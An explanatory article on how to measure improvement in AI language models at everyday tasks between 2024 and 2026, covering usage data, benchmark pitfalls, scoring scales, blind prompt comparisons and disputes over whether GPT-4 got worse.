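# How much AI language models have improved at everyday tasks in two years, and how to measure it

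## What it means to say that a model has improved

A language model is an AI system trained on text that answers requests in words. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chatbots that run on language models. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of training. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Its developers then train it further to give answers that people or automatic checks rate as good. The finished model takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next token. A token is a chunk of text equal to roughly three-quarters of an English word. The model produces its reply one token at a time, and businesses that build on a model usually pay by the token.

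A chatbot combines a model with instructions and tools. ChatGPT has run on a series of models since its launch in November 2022. OpenAI also occasionally alters a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) and the standing instructions sent with every request, and it has added web search and image generation to the chatbot. Someone who finds ChatGPT better than it was two years ago may be noticing any of these changes.

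In late 2024 ChatGPT's best-known models were GPT-4o, a quick general-purpose model, and o1, which works through a problem at length before answering. Their main rivals were Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The leading models of late 2026 are Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with achievements that include large software migrations and two solved problems in the physics of black holes. Whether the same model is better at everyday tasks, such as writing a letter to a landlord, is a separate question, and the answer is harder to find.

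An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as email or a browser, to act over several steps. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it works inside an interactive environment, such as a desktop, and alternates between observing that environment and acting on it. If a user asks for help answering an invitation, a chatbot drafts a reply, while an agent can also check the date in the calendar and send the reply.

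A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring, used to compare models. One of the best known, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Because the tasks and the scoring stay the same, scores from 2024 and 2026 may be comparable.

### What people ask for

The fullest evidence on everyday use comes from OpenAI's records. Chatterji and colleagues randomly sampled about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans, from May 2024 to June 2025, and had a language model sort one message from each by topic. No person read these messages, so the researchers checked the model's sorting against human judgments on a public collection of chats. Three topics made up about 77% of use at the end of the period. Practical guidance, which covers how-to advice, tutoring, ideas and health or fitness questions, accounted for about 29%, while writing and seeking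 information accounted for about 24% each. Computer programming made up only 4.2% of messages over the whole period.

OpenAI has since extended the series. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines the new files, which are based on a million requests a month.

| Share of consumer ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
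| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

About one ChatGPT message in five is now a request for information, close to the share for writing (Southern, *ChatGPT Data*, 2026). The new series does not exactly match the 2025 paper, because OpenAI enlarged the monthly sample and restated the earlier months (Rijo, *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot*, 2026). It also leaves out company accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use, as OpenAI acknowledges in *Signals individual data* (2026). Some of the fall in programming may be due to programmers moving to other tools.

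The most common uses depend on how conversations are sorted. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations that a panel of US adults shared with researchers, from July 2025 to June 2026. Health is the most common subject, and is the main subject of about one conversation in ten. Among Americans' work requests, the largest category is making decisions, at 21.6% (Rijo, *Americans use ChatGPT at work most to make decisions*, 2026).

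Few benchmarks resemble this list. Miller and Tang (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, took the hundred most common job tasks in some four million requests to Claude, sorted them into six kinds of use, and searched for widely used benchmarks that test each kind. They found none for reviewing work or putting data in order, and only weak coverage of summarizing and generating text. The University of Sydney's *What are people actually doing with AI?*, a plain-language account of the same research, gives an example of each missing kind: checking a report for tone and clarity, and converting references to another citation style. Claude's users lean towards technical work, so the study is a poor guide to how common each use is among the public. The gap in testing is still real, and it affects common uses. In about two-thirds of the writing requests that Chatterji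 and colleagues counted, users ask ChatGPT to change or condense text they supply, and editing or criticism is the most frequent kind.

Tests of agents are similarly lopsided. Wang and colleagues mapped 43 agent benchmarks onto the US government's catalogue of occupations and found that most of the effort went into computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US jobs. Management accounted for 1.4% of the test examples and legal work for 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields happens on a computer. They attribute this largely to test-makers favouring tasks that are easy to state and check.

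A benchmark's name also may not show exactly what it tests. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney and colleagues, 2026) points out that a "poetry" benchmark may contain no haikus. A model could therefore score well on it and still write bad haikus for a user who wants them.

### The best model, the same money, the user

People who say that AI has improved may mean that the best model is better, that the models available at a fixed price are better, or that the people using AI are better off. How much AI has improved can depend a good deal on which of these they mean.

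Suppose the best model of 2024 handled 60 out of 100 household tasks properly, at 10 cents a task. In 2026, the best model handles 90 at 50 cents a task, and a smaller one handles 80 at 10 cents. The frontier, meaning the best result reached by any model up to a given date, has risen by 30 percentage points. The success rate available at 10 cents a task has risen by 20 points. A headline could accurately report either figure as the improvement.

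An accuracy score doesn't measure what a model costs to use or how quickly it answers. Anthropic charges 8 dollars per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2 and 40 dollars per million output tokens. A 750-word answer is about a thousand tokens, so it costs around 4 cents, plus the cost of reading the request and of any working the model writes out first. For double the price, a fast mode produces tokens up to two and a half times as quickly, which is worth something to a person who is waiting.

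For household use, it is often more relevant to ask how much models have improved at a fixed price. According to Rijo, about three-quarters of requests on ChatGPT's free plan in September 2026 were unrelated to work. People who pay nothing do not necessarily get the strongest model.

How much a model helps depends on what the user does with its answer. Suppose an email takes ten minutes to write without a model. With one, the user spends two minutes checking the draft and, if it is no good, writes the email from scratch. At a success rate of 60%, the average time is 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 6 minutes. At 80%, it is 4 minutes. Even with a perfect model, the user would spend two minutes checking each draft, unless they trusted the model enough to stop.

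Collis and Brynjolfsson, cited by Chatterji and colleagues, used choice experiments to estimate the value of generative AI to its users. They estimated that the benefit to US users, beyond what they paid, was at least 97 billion dollars in 2024. That figure covers a single year, so showing a change would require a second estimate made with the same method. Growing use alone doesn't show how much the models improved either. Messages per user rose in every group of ChatGPT users, whatever their sign-up date, and Chatterji and colleagues attribute this both to better models and to people slowly discovering uses for what the models could already do.

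### Points, failures and odds

Even for one model, one price and one test, the size of an improvement depends on the scale used to measure it. In an invented example, a new model raises the score from 60% to 80% on one benchmark and from 90% to 95% on another. The first gain is 20 percentage points and the second is 5, but both halve the error rate.

If one model's success rate rises from 60% to 80% and another's rises from 90% to 95%, the first gain looks four times as large, at 20 percentage points against 5. But both models halved their failures, the first from 40 per hundred tasks to 20 and the second from 10 to 5.

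A third scale, common in statistics, uses the odds of success, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. For a success rate *p*,

$$\text{log-odds}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

For the first result, ln(0.60/0.40) = ln 1.5 = 0.405 and ln(0.80/0.20) = ln 4 = 1.386, a gain of 0.981. For the second, ln(0.90/0.10) = ln 9 = 2.197 and ln(0.95/0.05) = ln 19 = 2.944, a gain of 0.747. On this scale the first improvement is still larger, but only by about a third. Both improvements halve the failures, which by itself doubles the odds. The first gain is larger because the odds also count successes, which grow by a third in the first result and by about an eighteenth in the second.

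| | 60% to 80% | 90% to 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 20 | 5 |
| Failures per 100 tasks | 40 to 20 | 10 to 5 |
| Odds of success | 1.5 to 4 | 9 to 19 |
| Gain in log-odds | 0.981 | 0.747 |

Log-odds are useful for comparing tests of different difficulty. A gain of 1 on this scale raises a score from 50% to 73%, but from 90% only to 96%, and from 99% to 99.6%. If a model's ability rises steadily each year, and ability works roughly like log-odds, its score on any one benchmark will climb quickly through the middle of the range and then flatten near the top. A flattening score curve is therefore weak evidence that progress has slowed.

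Which scale to use depends on what one wants to know. In the email example, every failed draft wastes the same ten minutes, so the time saved is proportional to the change in percentage points. The first improvement saves two minutes per email and the second saves half a minute. Someone who has to deal with complaints will care more that there are half as many of them.

Small gains near the top are also harder to tell from luck. If each score came from its own random sample of 100 tasks, the difference between scores would typically vary by chance by about 6 points in the first comparison and nearly 4 in the second. The 20-point gain is more than three times the chance variation, but the 5-point gain is only slightly larger than it, and being confident of a gain that small would take something like a thousand tasks.

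### Ten steps in a row

The last few points matter a lot when an agent has to get many steps right in a row, as it does when booking a trip or filing an expense claim. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, and errors are independent (a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another), the chance that all *n* steps succeed is *pⁿ*.

A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step task about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). A gain of 4 percentage points per step therefore adds 30 points on the whole task. Cutting the failure rate per step to a fifth also makes the longest task that the model is more likely than not to finish about five times as long, from 13 steps to 68.

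Conversely, when per-step accuracy is low, a large gain in it can make little practical difference. A model that improves from 60% to 80% per step, an impressive jump on a benchmark of single questions, goes from completing 0.6% of ten-step tasks to completing 11%. Both versions are close to useless to someone who wants the whole task done. Agents can therefore seem to become useful suddenly after years of steady gains in per-step accuracy.

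The formula assumes that steps fail independently, which is often untrue in practice. For example, a model might be unable to read one file format, which turns up in 5% of jobs, but make no other mistakes. Its average success rate per step is 95%, and it completes 95% of its ten-step jobs, because all of its failures are in the same few jobs. An agent that checks its own work may also do better than the formula predicts, since it can fix a wrong step before it does harm. But later steps can be harder than early ones because there is more to keep track of, and then a success rate measured on short tasks overestimates success on long ones. The formula is therefore a rough guide to why reliability matters, and long tasks need to be tested separately.

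### What else moves a score

A score can rise even if the model has not changed. With agents, the usual reason is a change in the harness, the software that gives a model instructions and tools during a test and passes on its actions. Suppose an old model scored 40% in 2024 and a new one scores 70% in 2026 in a better harness. If the old model would score 50% in the new harness, then 10 of the 30 points came from the software. The only way to find out is to rerun the old model in the new harness.

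Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model works through a problem before answering. It affects the model's score, cost and waiting time, so two published scores for the same model can differ. If an old model is tested on a low setting and a new one on the highest, the difference in their scores reflects both better training and more spending on reasoning.

Grading adds uncertainty when a task has no single right answer. Graders then often use a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. For a letter claiming a refund from an airline, the rubric might ask for the flight number, the sum claimed and a date for reply. A dull letter with all three would score higher than a persuasive one without the date. To save money, test-makers often use a model judge, a language model that grades other models' answers. Miller and Tang object to one summarizing benchmark because it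 lacks a consistent comparison with human judgment.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. The highest meaningful score is often below 100%, because tests contain mistakes. Miller and Tang cite an error rate of about 6.5% for MMLU's questions, and 57% for its virology section, at a time when most modern models were scoring close to 90%. Above that level, a good part of any further gain would come from agreeing with a faulty answer key.

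Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which can raise the model's score without improving its ability. This is a particular concern when comparing models across two years. A benchmark published in 2023 was new to that year's models, but its questions, and discussions of the answers, may have been online for three years by the time developers gathered training data for a 2026 model. Test-makers can keep their questions private or write new ones, but it is difficult to make sure that new questions are as hard as the ones they replace.

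## Giving old and new models the same prompt

The most direct way to compare two models is to give both the same prompt (the text of a request) and read the answers. Magazines, bloggers and OpenAI have published such comparisons, and the differences are often striking. Most of these comparisons have faults, but a reader can run one at home in an afternoon that avoids many of them.

### Published comparisons

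Asterisk's *Growing Up Overnight* (June 2023) gave four prompts to models dating from 2016 to 2022 and printed the answers without scoring them. One prompt asked how AI would change the world. LM-1B (2016) produced broken sentences, including one about a magazine's daughter called Hebe. OpenAI's first GPT (2018) wrote a scene from a novel that included a harvest ceremony. GPT-2 (2019) wrote a paragraph of business prose that introduced a list of companies but named only Netflix. GPT-3.5 (2022) gave a sensible, rather bland summary. The comparison is dated and covers six years rather than two, but the differences are so large that scores would add little.

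Part of the last jump came from GPT-3.5's further training on human feedback. The earlier models only continued the text they were given, so they might respond to a question as if it were the first line of a story.

In August 2025, just after releasing GPT-5, OpenAI published five of its models' answers to the same 14 prompts. The models were GPT-1 (2018), GPT-2 (2019), text-davinci-001 (a 2021 version of GPT-3), GPT-4 (the March 2023 version), and GPT-5. *GPT-1 was a comedic genius*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists all 14 prompts. Several are everyday questions, such as whether raw meat is safe, what tax a gambler owes on $175,000 won in Las Vegas, and what to ask a doctor about statins. GPT-1 responded to the question about meat with a story about a man who wants coffee and lets himself into a mildewed room.

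Only GPT-4 and GPT-5, released about 29 months apart, come close to a two-year comparison, and the differences between them are subtler. The first prompt is a question about what the model would say to a future OpenAI model. GPT-4 began by explaining that an AI language model has no personal desires, then listed five suitable topics. GPT-5 went along with the idea and asked what it was like to be the other model. It is hard to say how much of this large change in manner is a change in ability.

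Readers disagreed even about which answers were better. In vinhnx's *OpenAI Progress* (2025), a thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News about the page, one commenter found the 2021 model's 50-word story about a sentient toaster much better than GPT-4's or GPT-5's. Another thought GPT-5's was significantly better than the 2021 model's. A third counted exactly 50 words in GPT-5's story but lost count at around 80 in the 2021 model's, so GPT-5 had followed the length instruction more closely.

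Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes a newsletter on AI, has reused some of his prompts for years. His *Change blindness* (2024) covers the 21 months since the newsletter began in November 2022. He gives image generators the prompt "otter on a plane using wifi". He asks language models for six rhyming lines about a haircut, with every word beginning with S, a challenge taken from a story by Stanisław Lem. GPT-3's attempt broke the rule and made no sense. Claude 3.5 was the only model that succeeded. Yet in the same post, Mollick wrote that language models had seemed "a bit stuck" at GPT-4's level since 2023.

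Change blindness is a psychology term for failing to notice a large change in a scene, for instance because it happens gradually or during an interruption. Mollick uses the term only as a title, but it applies to chatbots too. Someone who uses a chatbot every week sees it improve a little at a time and soon forgets what the old answers were like. With a saved answer from 2022, they can compare old and new without relying on memory.

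The journalist Alex Hughes had no such record. For Tom's Guide's *I've been using ChatGPT for over 2 years*, published in 2025, Hughes tried five kinds of prompt on the current ChatGPT: recent news, a task with several steps, original fiction, descriptions of the senses, and trick questions. Hughes found that ChatGPT had improved at all five but was still "painfully bad" at comedy. But Hughes compared the new answers with memories of how ChatGPT used to behave and did not rerun an old model. People may forget how bad the old answers were, which would understate the improvement, or remember only the most striking failures, which would overstate it.

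Amanda Caswell gave GPT-5 and GPT-4 the same seven prompts for Tom's Guide's *GPT-5 vs GPT-4* in August 2025. The prompts covered tasks such as a week of gluten-free meals for $75 using only a microwave and a toaster oven, comfort after losing a job, and a to-do list. GPT-5 won all seven. The article calls the older model just "GPT-4", which could mean the original from March 2023 or GPT-4o from May 2024, so the models were released either a little over two years apart or a little over one.

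### What a pair of answers can show

One good answer proves that a model can produce it. The haircut poem is informative because a model is very unlikely to write six rhyming lines of S-words by accident. One bad answer proves much less, since the next attempt might be fine. To conclude that the newer model is better at everyday tasks, we also need prompts that resemble what people ask for, typical answers, a fair judge, and a comparison in which only the model has changed.

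Testers often choose prompts because they show a difference. In *Sign of the future* (2026), Mollick asked models from o3, then a year old, to the new GPT-5.5 Pro for a 3D simulation of a harbour town from 3000 BCE to 3000 AD. Only the newest produced a town that evolved instead of just swapping its buildings. Mollick explains that he chose this prompt because models are best at programming, and many of the old weaknesses, such as counting the letters in a word, no longer separate them. Few people ask a chatbot for such a simulation, though. Mollick also complains that GPT-5.5's long fiction had the same faults as every earlier generation's, including ornate sentences, characters who all talk alike and the name Mara. A test made up of requests for stories would have shown far less progress.

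The choice of models also affects how large the improvement looks. OpenAI left GPT-4o off its page, as commenters on Hacker News pointed out, although many people had been using it until GPT-5 arrived. For those users, the improvement was smaller than a comparison with the GPT-4 of 2023 suggests.

Chance is another problem. A model draws each token from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt usually gets a different answer each time. OpenAI's page gives one answer per model, and one Hacker News reader called the answers cherry-picked and asked to see a whole distribution. Suppose an old model writes a good toaster story 30% of the time and a new one 60% of the time. If each writes one story, the new model has the better one 42% of the time (0.6 × 0.7) and the old model 12% of the time. In the other 46%, both stories are good or both are bad. A single pair of stories would fail to show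 that the new model is better 58% of the time.

Picking the best of several answers changes the result again. In *The recent history of AI in 32 otters*, a 2025 post that MarketNews reprinted, Mollick chose the best of the first four images for every otter. This is fair because the rule is the same for each generator, but it measures what a user can get by making several attempts. In the toaster example, the new model writes a good story twice as often as the old one, but the best of four stories would be good 76% of the time with the old model (1 − 0.7⁴) and 97% with the new one.

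Caswell knew which answers came from GPT-5, and described one of them as the work of "a seasoned detective". If the models had been equally good and each verdict a coin toss, one model would have won all seven in only one test out of 64. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the result could reflect either a better model or a judge who expected one. Expectations can also count against the new model. One Hacker News commenter complained that GPT-5 "almost always" began by praising the question, and would probably have chosen GPT-4 in a blind test. Another commenter found such praise in three of the 14 answers.

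A famous prompt may be in the training data. One of Asterisk's prompts was "It was the best of times", and GPT-3.5 reproduced the opening of Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities* almost word for word. This shows that the model had learned a much-copied passage, but it is little evidence of how well the model would continue a paragraph someone had written themselves. Hughes's trick questions have a similar weakness, since the one about whether a kilogram of feathers weighs more than a kilogram of bricks is an old joke.

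The best-studied case is a prompt that the programmer Simon Willison gives to every major new model, asking it to draw a pelican riding a bicycle by writing code. In *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, Willison (2025) argued that a developer who trained for the prompt would get caught, because Willison would also try other animals on other vehicles. Castillo (2026), in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, ran that check with eight animals, six vehicles and seven models. Each model drew every combination three times, and a model judge scored the 1,008 pictures from 1 to 5. Pelicans on bicycles ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. After adjusting for the difficulty of each combination, Castillo found that no model drew pelicans on bicycles significantly better than its other drawings would predict. The estimates were uncertain by about 0.6 points either way, so the test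 could have missed a small boost. The same check is still worth using when a model solves a well-known riddle, by changing the objects and numbers and asking again.

Some prompts are too easy to separate the models. Caswell asked for a web page with "Hello, world!" on a pink background and an explanation for beginners, and faulted GPT-4 for a complicated choice of font and for explaining too much. These are fair complaints about convenience, but both models evidently could make a web page. The problem grows as models improve. In September 2026, Tom's Guide's *I tested ChatGPT-6 vs Claude Opus 5.5 with 5 everyday prompts* began by saying that both models could do far more than most users ask of them. A tie on such prompts may mean that the user doesn't need a better model, but it isn't evidence that the models are equally capable. Epoch AI, a research group, found dramatic benchmark gains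 both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, yet one commenter on OpenAI's page saw no real difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

### A better model or a better product

The first improvement on Hughes's list is that ChatGPT can now answer questions about the past few days. Hughes credits this mostly to web search, which is a feature of the product, not the model. The original ChatGPT could not have known last week's news however capable its model was, and the same model might have answered many of these questions correctly if it had a search tool. The improvement is real for users, but it isn't evidence that the model got better.

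Caswell's last prompt has the same weakness. It begins "You remember I love sci-fi, hate long emails and have ADHD", which invites ChatGPT to use its memory, a feature that carries details from one conversation to another. If memory worked differently in the two browser windows, that may partly explain the better to-do list. The prompt is also a poor test of memory because it repeats the details ChatGPT is supposed to remember.

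Products now change so much that the old prompt may no longer be the natural one. Mollick's *Three Years from GPT-3 to Gemini 3* (2025) starts from a 2022 post in which an AI wrote about a candy-powered starship escaping from otters. Mollick showed the post to Google's new Gemini 3 and asked it to demonstrate how far AI had come, and it built a playable game. Google launched Antigravity, software for running agents, at the same time, and Mollick used it with Gemini 3 for longer jobs, such as checking old predictions against the web. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*, by August 2026 ChatGPT could work on some websites that require a login and could start a task when an email arrived. A 2024 model in a plain chat window could do neither, but comparing it with the 2026 product would not show how much of the difference came from the model.

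The opposite mistake is to assume that one name always refers to one model. When GPT-5 came out, ChatGPT automatically chose which version would answer. Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), warned that a user who asked "GPT-5" sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst. At high reasoning effort, GPT-5 topped the ranking of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, but at minimal effort it ranked below GPT-4.1, an older model. Someone who tested ChatGPT with a single prompt that week could have been testing either version.

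So to compare models, a tester has to keep the features the same. OpenAI did this in one of its own tests by switching on web search for both models, and *Introducing GPT-5* reports that GPT-5's answers to typical ChatGPT prompts were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error. To compare products, the tester can leave every feature on, but should describe the result as a comparison of products.

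### A blind test at home

The simplest source of test prompts is the user's own chat history. For a fair test, the user can pick 20 past requests by a fixed rule, such as every tenth conversation, and settle the list before seeing any new answers. A history from 2024 consists largely of things the user had found the old model could do, and a recent one will lean towards the new model's strengths, so ten requests from each period are fairer than 20 from one. The list should exclude requests that make no sense without the messages before them and anything too private to send again.

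The tester starts a fresh conversation for each prompt, with memory and personal instructions off and web search either on or off for both models. The tester writes down the exact model names and the reasoning effort, then collects three answers from each model.

Next, a friend can hide the models' names from the judge by pasting the answers into a document in pairs, tossing a coin for each pair to decide which answer goes on the left. The friend should also cut phrases that reveal the model, such as GPT-4's frequent "As an AI language model". The judge should check any important facts before choosing, because a wrong answer can be well written. The model that wins at least two of the three pairs wins the prompt. Public voting sites use much the same method, with millions of votes.

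The sign test shows whether the final count could easily be luck. It starts by supposing that the models are equally good for this user, so that each prompt is a fair coin toss. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely ways for 20 tosses to fall. The number of ways in which the new model wins exactly 15 is 15,504, and for 16, 17, 18, 19 and 20 wins it is 4,845, 1,140, 190, 20 and 1. So

$$P(\text{15 or more wins}) = \frac{15504+4845+1140+190+20+1}{1048576} = \frac{21700}{1048576} \approx 2.1\%$$

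The old model could just as easily have won 15 by luck. The two-sided test counts both possibilities, which doubles the figure to about 4%.

| Wins for the leading model, out of 20 | Chance of a result at least this lopsided if the models are equal |
|---|---|
| 13 | 26% |
| 14 | 12% |
| 15 | 4% |
| 16 | 1.2% |
| 17 | 0.3% |

By the usual convention, a result counts as evidence of a real difference if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. A model needs 15 wins out of 20 to meet that threshold, though 15 wins are not much stronger evidence than 14. Ties are left out, so with six ties, for example, a model needs 12 wins out of the remaining 14.

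The calculation counts the 20 prompts rather than the 60 pairs the user judged. A prompt that suits one model is likely to suit it all three times, so treating the 60 pairs as independent would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The extra answers still make the result for each prompt depend less on one unusually good or bad answer.

A test with 20 prompts can reliably detect only a big difference. If the new model would win 80% of the user's prompts in the long run, it has about an 80% chance of reaching 15 wins. If it would win 70%, which is still a clear advantage, the chance is only about 42%. A result of 13 or 14 wins therefore doesn't show that the models are equal. The best response is to repeat the test with a larger set of new prompts. Adding prompts one at a time until the result looks convincing would make these probabilities wrong, because each added prompt is another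 chance to get a convincing result by luck.

The count also doesn't show how much better the winning answers were. Before uncovering the names, it helps to note whether each answer was good enough to use. The new model might win 16 comparisons on wording alone when the old model's answers were usable for 17 prompts and its own for 19. The user would then save little time by switching.

### When the old model has been withdrawn

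Old models can become unavailable quickly. In August 2025, paying users could still choose GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so TechRadar could test both models for *I tested ChatGPT-5 vs ChatGPT-4o with 5 prompts* (2025). OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, along with GPT-4.1 and the original GPT-5, according to its *Model Release Notes*. When GPT-5 Pro's successor came out in November 2025, Willison noted that GPT-5 Pro would be available for only 90 more days.

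The first place to look for a withdrawn model is the developer's API, the paid service programmers use to send requests directly to a model. OpenAI kept GPT-4o in its API when it removed the model from ChatGPT, though it may retire models from the API later. Where there is a choice, it is better to use a version with a date in its name, such as gpt-4-0314, which appears on OpenAI's progress page. Both models should run through the API because ChatGPT adds its own instructions and tools.

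If the old model is no longer available there either, its answers may survive in the user's chat history. The user can send the original requests to the new model and compare the replies blind, as before. There will usually be only one old answer per prompt, so it is fairer to compare it with a single new answer than with the best of several. Questions about news or prices are best left out because those have changed since. Saved conversations may also make the old model look better than it was if the user reworded a request until it worked, so it is best to use the first version of each request and the first reply to it.

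If no one saved the old model's answers, a tester can use another model of the same age, ideally one whose weights are free to download and so can't be withdrawn. The result then applies to the substitute, not to the model the user remembers.

Anyone who wants to make this comparison in 2028 can prepare now by saving three answers to each of 20 ordinary requests, along with the settings, the model's full name and the date. The date matters because a company can change a model without renaming it, as OpenAI did on 10 February 2026 when it altered the tone of GPT-5.2 Instant.

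## Two disputes over whether models had stalled or got worse

In mid-2023 many ChatGPT users said that GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March, had got worse. OpenAI denied having degraded it. In 2025 some people who built products on language models complained that they saw little benefit from new ones, even though benchmark scores kept rising.

### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In 2023 OpenAI let developers choose between two dated copies of GPT-4, one from March and one from June. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave both copies the same questions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In one test, they asked whether each of 500 numbers was prime (divisible only by 1 and itself) and told the model to think step by step before answering yes or no. The March copy was right 97.6% of the time and the June copy 2.4%, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse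 over Time*.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), two computer scientists at Princeton, pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that all 500 numbers were prime, so the right answer was always yes. They repeated the test on 500 composite (non-prime) numbers, each the product of two primes above 30, so that a model could not get the answer from the last digit. The March copy nearly always called these prime too, while the June copy nearly always called them composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both copies were guessing and that only the usual guess had changed.

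Suppose a model can't test for primes and always answers "prime". It scores 100% on a list of primes. If an update makes it always answer "composite", its score on the same list falls to zero, although it is no better or worse at the task. On a list that is half primes and half composites, it would have scored 50% before and after the update.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers to their test, and GPT-4's accuracy fell less, from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June. If its accuracy on the primes was still 97.6% in March and 2.4% in June, it must have got 70.4% of the composites right in March (2 × 84.0 − 97.6) and 99.8% in June (2 × 51.1 − 2.4).

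| | 500 primes | 500 composites | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model that always answers "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| A model that always answers "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| A model that checks only the last digit | 100% | about 67% | about 84% |

The new figures were public by August 2023, when Slashdot's *ChatGPT Is Getting Dumber at Basic Math* (2023) reported them. GPT-4's March score of 84% is weak evidence that it could test for primes then and had lost the skill by June. Chen and colleagues drew the composites at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about 67% of the composites in that range are multiples of 2 or 5. A model that rejected those and called everything else prime would also score about 84%. GPT-4 may have used a better method, but Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that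 its March answers listed the possible divisors and then gave a conclusion without dividing by any of them.

Another test in the revised paper is harder to explain by guessing. A number is "happy" if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits gives 1. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to work out step by step how many happy numbers there were in a short interval. The right answer varied from 0 to 4, and GPT-4 got it 83.6% of the time in March but only 35.2% in June. Its average answer shrank from 2,163.5 characters to 10. When the prompt did not ask for step-by-step working, GPT-4 scored 27.0% in March and 32.0% in June. So the June version was no worse at answering directly, but it had stopped writing out its working when asked to, and without the working it usually got the count wrong.

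### Ability and behaviour

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's abilities (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does in response to a particular prompt). In their account, abilities come from the first stage of training, while the cheaper second stage, which developers repeat often, mainly shapes behaviour. An update between March and June could therefore easily change how GPT-4 answered, but would be unlikely to remove an ability. The distinction is less neat now, because reasoning models such as o1 owe much of their skill at mathematics to later training, but it is still useful for interpreting a changed score.

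The programming test shows why. Chen and colleagues took 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that checks solutions automatically, and told GPT-4 to return only code. The share of answers that ran and passed fell from 52% for the March copy to 10% for the June copy. The June copy had begun to wrap its code in the marks that chat windows use to format code, which LeetCode rejected. With the marks removed, the June copy passed 70% of the problems and the March copy still passed 52%, so GPT-4 had become better at these problems.

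A change in how a model formats its replies can also make a newer version look more improved than it is. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4 with a program that looked up facts in Wikipedia and accepted replies only in a set format. GPT-4 scored 1.2% in March and 37.8% in June. In one March example, it correctly identified two politicians as Democrats, but the program could not read the reply and returned an error.

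A lower score under one prompt is therefore good evidence that a model's behaviour has changed, but much weaker evidence that it has lost an ability. To show that an ability is gone, a tester has to try several reasonable prompts and find that the new model fails with all of them. The most likely real decline in the study is on a US medical licensing exam, where GPT-4's score fell from 86.6% to about 82%, but 12.2% of its answers had changed, some of them from wrong to right.

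The users who complained may still have noticed real problems. Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws as the novelty wore off, which would be roughly the reverse of change blindness. Narayanan and Kapoor suggested that an update could also break prompts that people had worked out by trial and error. A spreadsheet that depends on answers in a fixed format could then stop working, even if the model could still produce that format with a different prompt.

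### A start-up that saw little gain

Dean Valentine co-founded ZeroPath, a company that uses language models to search software for security flaws. In March 2025, Valentine wrote in *On Recent AI Model Progress* that the company had tried almost every major new model and hardly any had helped. The post spread after Valentine put it on LessWrong as "Recent AI model progress feels mostly like bullshit" (Romero, 2025, *Even Optimists Say Recent AI Progress Feels Mostly Like Bullshit*).

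ZeroPath started work in June 2024 with GPT-4o. When it switched to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its results on its private benchmark jumped. Claude 3.6 (the nickname for an October 2024 update to 3.5 Sonnet) then brought a small gain, and Claude 3.7 a smaller one. OpenAI's reasoning models made no significant difference to the benchmark results or to the number of new flaws ZeroPath's developers found. The product had improved a lot since August 2024, which Valentine credited to ordinary engineering. Founders of AI start-ups in other industries described the same pattern of impressive benchmark scores followed by mediocre results in use.

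Valentine's evidence is stronger because ZeroPath had money at stake and good reason to hope that a new model would help. But it covers only about seven months and one kind of work. Finding a flaw in a large program means searching through more code than a model can read at once, working out what the program is supposed to protect, and understanding it well enough to see where the protection fails. Valentine knew of no public benchmark that tested this.

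### Three explanations

Valentine first asked whether AI companies were cheating. They have strong incentives to exaggerate, and nearly all the benchmarks they published with new models had test questions that anyone could download. Valentine guessed that cheating was part of the explanation but not all of it.

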